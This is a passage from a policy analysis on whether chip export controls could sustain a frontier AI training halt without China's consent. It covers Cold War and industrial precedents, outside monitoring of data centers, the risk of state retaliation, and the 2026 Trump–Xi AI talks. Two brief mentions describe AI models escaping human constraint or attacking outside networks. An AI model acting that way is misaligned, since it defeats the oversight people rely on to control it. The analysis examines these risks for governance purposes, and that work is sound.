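CoCom's treatment of China changed with politics. During the Korean War, it applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain stopped applying the stricter rules in 1957 because it wanted the trade. In the 1980s the members relaxed the rules for China further because they saw it as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. A halt that relied on export controls would fail if the allies relaxed them in the same way.

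CoCom had a harder technical task than today's coalition because dozens of companies made most of the goods on its lists, whereas only one makes EUV machines. But its economic task was easier. The Soviet Union bought little from the West and supplied little that Western factories could not replace, while China is a leading customer for chipmaking tools and refines most of the world's rare earths. CoCom's members also all feared the Soviet army, which had divisions in the middle of Europe, while the Dutch and the Koreans do not currently fear Chinese AI to a similar degree.

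### Britain's ban on textile machinery

Britain tried to keep its industrial lead on its own. In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, and between 1750 and the 1780s it banned the export of most textile machinery and the tools for making it. Smugglers took machines abroad in pieces, hidden among other goods.

The skilled workers did more damage. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 without any drawings and rebuilt the spinning machines in Rhode Island largely from memory. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, started building wool machinery in what is now Belgium in 1799. Parliament lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and those on machinery in 1843. Machine makers had campaigned for repeal, arguing that the ban only encouraged foreigners to build their own machines, which is essentially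 Huang's argument about chips. Many textile manufacturers wanted to keep the ban.

The comparison does not work for hardware. A good mechanic with a workshop could reproduce a spinning frame, but an EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, and China has worked for years on a replacement without bringing one into production. The comparison works much better for training methods, because a researcher who moves from California to Beijing can carry the important ideas past customs in memory, as Slater did.

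### How a halt would change the incentives

Today's controls cost American companies little because the AI boom uses every chip TSMC can make. A halt would end at least the part of the boom that depends on training ever larger models. Nvidia would still sell chips to run existing models, but customers would have much less reason to keep expanding their data centers.

Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, or about $385 billion a year. If a halt cut that in half, selling the 3.4 million chips in the license applications at an assumed $30,000 each would bring in about $100 billion, enough to replace roughly half of the first year's loss. Nvidia now treats China as a market it can ignore, but after such a loss China would be its best remaining prospect.

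The same reasoning applies to its suppliers. TSMC would order fewer machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and Nvidia would buy less HBM from SK Hynix. Chinese companies would want all the machines and memory that TSMC and Nvidia no longer bought. Because there would be chips to spare, the former officials' objection that each chip sold to China deprives an American developer of one would lose its force, and the January 2026 rule's requirement that sales to China not delay American orders would no longer restrict those sales. American AI developers now have a commercial interest in strict controls, because they compete with the Chinese labs and buy the same chips. Under a halt they would have less reason to lobby against Nvidia.

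Governments could compensate the companies by buying surplus chips, paying for unused factory capacity, or placing long-term orders for machines that make ordinary chips. A fund of $100 billion a year would match the Chinese orders in the example above. That is about a tenth of the American defense budget of around $1 trillion. No government has proposed such a fund.

Fear of AI would help keep the controls in place. A government would not order a halt unless many voters and officials believed that more capable models could cause a catastrophe. Having forbidden its own companies to train such models, it could hardly let Nvidia sell China the chips to do so. Events in 2026 give this some support, since a smuggling scandal was enough to revive measures that Nvidia had defeated a year earlier. But that scandal was about China's military and a suspected spy, and in the survey Banks cited, 64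 percent said chip trade policy should give priority to keeping China from gaining a military advantage in AI. People who want to hold China back for that reason might not support a halt at home.

Allies might also become more willing to keep the controls in place. Washington now asks Dutch and Japanese companies to give up sales to protect an American lead, from which they gain only indirectly. In a halt, the controls would protect the Netherlands and Japan from the same danger as everyone else. But a government that doubted the danger would see only the lost sales and the risk to its supply of magnets.

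Political will would be strongest at the beginning, probably just after some frightening incident. If the halt worked, years would pass without a catastrophe, and voters would begin to ask whether the danger had been real, while companies would still be reporting losses from the controls every quarter. CoCom's members kept up their controls for four decades because the Soviet military threat remained visible, and they dissolved the committee just over two years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

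## What changes when China has not agreed

Even if the allies kept every control in place for ten years, the United States would still need to know what China was doing with the chips it already had. Under an agreement, China would admit inspectors to its data centers, account for its chips, restrict its own research and promise not to race. Export controls would not oblige China to do any of this, so American officials would have to rely on what they could observe from outside.

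### Watching data centers without inspectors

In the plan Barnett describes, inspectors check what chips are doing as well as where they are. Ideally, monitoring equipment would distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing much else. States that did not trust the equipment could demand to see every job run on a rival's chips. As a last resort, the rival could switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that the power was off.

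Satellite images show how large a data center is, how much cooling it has and whether it is running. But a cluster looks much the same from orbit whether it is training a language model or recommending videos. Electricity use gives a hint, because training continues day and night while demand from users falls at night. But an operator can hide this pattern by giving idle chips other work.

Even the size of a known site is uncertain. Cottier and Bye estimate Horinger's size at 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The difference is more than three times what a 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs, and there is no sign that Huawei was trying to hide the site.

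A government that wanted to mislead anyone watching by satellite could build underground, put chips in an old factory, or install decoy cooling units. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to check their arms agreements, but in 1972 each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal weapons from them. If export controls were imposed without China's consent, China would have made neither promise.

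### How much could stay hidden

Power use is probably the best clue to a secret cluster. Based on the figures for Horinger, Huawei's chips need about 2.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling, and Nvidia's need about half that. A secret program could also train slowly, since nobody would be competing with it during a halt. The table shows what a one-year training run would need.

| Training run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Power with Nvidia chips (megawatts) | Power with Huawei chips (megawatts) |
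|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 790 | 1 | 2 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 7,900 | 10 | 19 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 79,000 | 95 | 190 |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | 790,000 | 950 | 1,900 |

A large aluminum smelter, the kind of site where CSIS thought China might hide a cluster, uses several hundred megawatts or more. A cluster of 10 or 20 megawatts would add only a few percent to that. A cluster of 100 or 200 megawatts would be harder to disguise, though the smelter could cut its metal production to free up power. A cluster for a run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would use as much power as one or two nuclear reactors produce and would take 40 percent of China's chips from their current users. A competent secret program could therefore probably complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP unnoticed, and perhaps one of 10<sup>27</sup>.

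Counting chips would not reveal such a program. Outsiders can compare trade records, read public tenders and estimate factory output, but their estimates of China's stock range from 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. A year-long run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need 79,000 chips, too few to detect within that range. Location checks would cover only chips exported after the checks became compulsory. Some of the best evidence also comes from China itself, such as its customs statistics and the procurement notices that C4ADS searched, and Beijing could stop publishing both.

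Without an agreement, though, China has less reason to hide anything. It could train a dangerous model openly at Horinger without breaking a promise, and would need secrecy only if it feared sabotage or tighter controls. American analysts might then spend less time looking for hidden sites than trying to work out what 2 million chips at known sites were used for.

### Research and promises

Restrictions on research are the hardest part of a halt to check from outside. Barnett thinks inspectors have one advantage, because so few people can advance frontier AI that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret program without anyone noticing. But a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers will probably keep them out of its classified research too, so its rivals cannot rule out a secret program even if there isn't one.

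Outsiders can watch who publishes, who changes jobs and who stops traveling. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. This kind of inference is weaker for AI, because companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

Open-weight models are much better evidence of what Chinese labs can do. British and American testers could measure Kimi K3's hacking skills because Moonshot had made the model available. As long as Chinese labs publish their best models, outsiders will know roughly how capable those labs are, with a delay of a few months. But a lab that built a dangerous model would have good reason to stop publishing, so outsiders could lose this evidence when they most need it.

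Spies might do better than any of these methods. A single well-placed source could tell Washington what a Chinese lab was training. But governments often can't reveal what their spies have learned, which makes it hard to use that intelligence to persuade voters and allies to accept the burdens of a halt.

China's consent would be valuable mostly because it would let inspectors in. A promise without inspections would be worth little. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then built a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

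### Whether a strong enough limit needs assurance

Barnett claims that almost any sustained restraint requires international verification and mutual assurance. A government with full control of its own AI companies may still worry that a rival will overtake it economically or militarily. Barnett says that refusing verification makes chips harder to track and can directly cause research limits to fail. Barnett adds that governments willing to accept much less assurance, and therefore less safety, would need fewer of these measures.

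The opposing view, that a halt doesn't need the consent of a country that lacks the means to break it, is right about many countries. North Korea's consent would add little today, because the country has few AI chips and no industry that could make them in quantity. Export controls alone could probably keep most countries from training a frontier model for years.

Because no inspector could check how much computing power China has, the limit would have to hold even on pessimistic assumptions. A cautious American official would assume that China had 2.9 million H100-equivalents, the top of the range, and could use all of them for a year. That would provide 3.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, or 370 times the upper bound for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. If China could pool only a quarter of those chips, the total would be about 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The danger threshold would have to be above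 one of these figures when the halt began, and stay above China's growing capacity as methods improved.

A limit that strong would make China's agreement unnecessary, but the United States would have to rely on its own estimate of the danger threshold, which nobody can yet measure. An agreement would make mistakes in that estimate easier to correct, though it wouldn't remove the uncertainty. If researchers found that a dangerous model took only a tenth of the expected compute, inspectors could enforce a stricter limit on chips already in China, while export controls could only stop more chips from arriving.

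A limit would also give China no assurance about the United States. Chinese officials would know that American companies had strong unreleased models on their servers and nine times as many chips. They would have only Washington's word that the companies had stopped. The United States could offer to let Chinese or neutral inspectors into its own data centers without asking for anything in return. That would weaken China's reason to race, though Congress would be very unlikely to accept it.

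### Doubt as a reason to resume

The game in Carlsmith's essay can show how much doubt a halting government can tolerate. In that game, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if the United States builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if China does, and 10 percent if nobody rushes. Let *p* be the probability that China will build it while the United States holds back. The risk from holding back, in percent, is then

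60*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 50*p*

This is lower than 50 when *p* is below 0.8, so a government with these beliefs should continue the halt even if it thinks China is more likely than not to cheat or race.

Now suppose a new president puts the risk from an American superintelligence at only 20 percent and agrees with the other numbers. Holding back is then the better choice only if *p* is below 0.2. With no inspectors in China, few intelligence agencies would put the chance that low. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a new administration could end a halt that the previous one considered justified, even if the evidence about China had not changed.

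Satellite images can't lower *p* much either. They can show that China is building a huge new cluster, but they can't rule out that it is training a dangerous model on an old one. AI companies that wanted to resume would point to things like new power lines in Inner Mongolia as evidence of such training, and officials could rarely prove them wrong.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty or inspectors. Some American officials suspected the Soviets of testing secretly underground and wanted to resume. The halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union announced a new series of tests at the end of August 1961 and began it the next day. The United States resumed two weeks later. Countries could at least detect large explosions from abroad with seismometers and air samples, but an AI training run gives off no comparable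 signal.

### How China might respond

China might stop as well. Its official writers take the danger seriously. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"; Qing Yuan, 2026) appeared on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. If China's leaders believed this, they could decide that superintelligence was too dangerous to build, particularly once the United States had stopped. They could also enforce that decision on Chinese companies more easily than Washington could on American ones.

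But a halt combined with a chip blockade would also give China reasons to speed up. It would show that Washington considered the technology decisive and give China a chance to take the lead. The state could pool compute, as CSIS expected it to. It could also order Chinese companies to share their methods and have the country's chip factories prioritize memory for AI over chips for phones.

China has responded to a technology embargo with a crash program before. In June 1959 the Soviet Union refused to give China a sample atomic bomb, and a year later it withdrew its advisers. Chinese leaders named their own bomb project "596", after the year and month of the refusal, and tested the weapon in October 1964, when China was far poorer than it is now. The precedent is imperfect, because Soviet experts had already helped to build some of the facilities, and because the basic design of an atomic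 bomb was known to work, whereas nobody has shown how to build superintelligence.

The third response would be retaliation. Besides restricting minerals, China could steal more model weights, or publish strong open-weight models so that the halt failed everywhere at once. It could also recruit countries that resented being left out. Qing Yuan accuses certain countries of forming exclusive clubs that ignore the developing world, and praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026. China could offer the organization's members models and data centers, and perhaps ask them for help buying chips.

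Some of these responses would conflict with each other. A crash program needs every chip China has, which leaves few to share with friendly countries. Publishing a dangerous model would put China at risk as well, so a cautious leadership might keep its best models secret.

### Stopping a program by force

If American intelligence discovered that China was close to building a dangerous model, export controls would offer few ways to stop it. The controls would already be as strict as the allies could make them, and China would already have the chips. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to handle a small number of states that refuse to cooperate. China is the hardest state to pressure in these ways.

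Hackers could corrupt a training run or damage the equipment that cools the chips. The best-known attack of this sort, the Stuxnet computer worm, destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. A missile strike on a data center would destroy more, but China could strike back with nuclear weapons.

American leaders considered this choice in the 1960s. In 1963, President Kennedy's envoy sounded out Moscow about joint action against China's bomb project, without success. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the following month. The case for attacking was stronger then than it would be now, because China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

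Sabotage might still be worth its risks if the alternative were human extinction, but a halt that relied on it would depend on more than export controls. The United States would have to find each program in time, attack it successfully and avoid a war, possibly several times during the halt.

### Controls as pressure for an agreement

Export controls could instead help to bring China into an agreement. Goldstein and Salib made this case in October 2026, soon after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to encourage a mutual deal. Washington would hold off on throttling if China agreed to pacing. If they are right about what China will refuse, that is a problem for Amodei's plan, in which the democracies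 use their lead to slow down and then invite China to coordinate while it is behind.

A shortage of chips gives China a reason to bargain, as its companies' rush to rent Nvidia chips abroad suggests. This pressure may be near its peak, because Huawei will have few foreign parts left in 2027 and its domestic output could grow quickly after that. If the American government wants to exchange chips for inspections, it would probably do better to propose the exchange soon.

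However, the Chinese government may want the chips less than its companies do. Beijing turned away most of the advanced chips that Washington approved for sale in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the "paucity of orders" for the H200 on China's wish to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Beijing might value the chips more if it expected to lose them for good, but its conduct suggests that offering access alone would win few concessions.

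Pressure also works only if the target gains by giving in. If the United States intended to keep the controls forever, China would get nothing from agreeing to a halt. So the same controls can't fully serve as both a permanent limit and something to trade away. As a compromise, the United States could sell China chips only for use in monitored data centers, where Barnett's plan would send all new chips anyway. China would get more compute for running existing models, and the United States would get the inspectors it wants. Chinese leaders would still have to believe that the chips would keep coming after the inspectors arrived.

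Critics think the controls have destroyed that belief. A deal needs trust as well as leverage. Washington imposed the controls to stay ahead of China, not to obtain a pause, so Chinese officials have little reason to believe that the controls would end if China agreed to stop. Qing Yuan blames successive rounds of unilateral export controls for a steady loss of trust between the great powers. The article says this loss has held back cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

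The criticism of American policy in Party journals has some force, though the Party has an obvious interest in blaming Washington and Beijing's own restrictions on minerals haven't built much trust either. After Washington's reversals of 2025 and 2026, a Chinese negotiator could fairly doubt that any promise about chips would outlast the president who made it.

Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* for keeping safety talks entirely separate from the economic contest: "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips." On this view, the two governments should aim only to learn what each fears from AI and how each is managing it, so that suspicion does not become an excuse to speed up. This is a realistic goal for a first round of talks. A halt would need far more, and it isn't clear what would persuade China to admit inspectors if chips and trade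 were excluded from the talks.

In Washington, the choice is more often between selling China chips and enforcing the controls. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group compares a transactional approach to China with strict enforcement of the controls on chips and compute, and considers a middle path more likely than either. A middle path would be a poor basis for a halt because China would keep getting chips through the gaps, weakening both the limit on its AI capability and the pressure on it to agree, while the remaining controls would still cause resentment.

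### What Chinese officials and experts say

Chinese commentators mostly described the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 as an attempt to hold China back. Qi quotes three of them in the *Global Times*. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument a cover for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them a decisive advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute for trade and economic cooperation, said Americans assume other countries will treat them as they would treat others.

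None of these three people works on AI safety, and a state newspaper chose them, so the article is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese AI researchers think. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was only slightly more diplomatic, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance of AI. Thorbecke reports that an account affiliated with the state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could turn into another effort to contain China.

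Some of the distrust comes from history. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American who met party advisers and heads of AI labs in Beijing recalls citing the Cold War as an example, because Washington and Moscow slowly learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets.

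President Xi Jinping's position combines concern about AI with opposition to export controls. In his July speech to the World AI Conference, quoted in Chen (2026), *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* ("China's three paths to leadership in global AI governance"), Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. In the same passage, he asked countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security or placing one country's security above another's. Chinese officials commonly use such language about American technology controls.

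Qing Yuan's article turns this position into a program for international cooperation that falls far short of a halt. It recommends starting with non-sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. It supports red lines for everyone, but also room for industry to experiment. It defends each state's right to choose how it regulates AI, which would be hard to reconcile with foreign inspectors in Chinese data centers.

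### The Trump–Xi meetings

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments did agree to set up an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not show that the talks are about superintelligence in particular. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

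Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new American rule on rented chips took effect. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into what it meant. Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

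The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it contains no military pledge. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how such a pledge would work. The pledge would also be very hard to verify, since an outsider can't tell from a missile launch whether a person or a program chose the target.

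Neither government announced anything that would limit training. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. The disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). This matches Campbell's expectation that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the two leaders might cooperate on a few of its worst dangers (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026).

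The incident channel may be the most useful result for a later halt. If each government told the other when one of its models escaped or attacked an outside network, both would gain some experience checking the other's claims about AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
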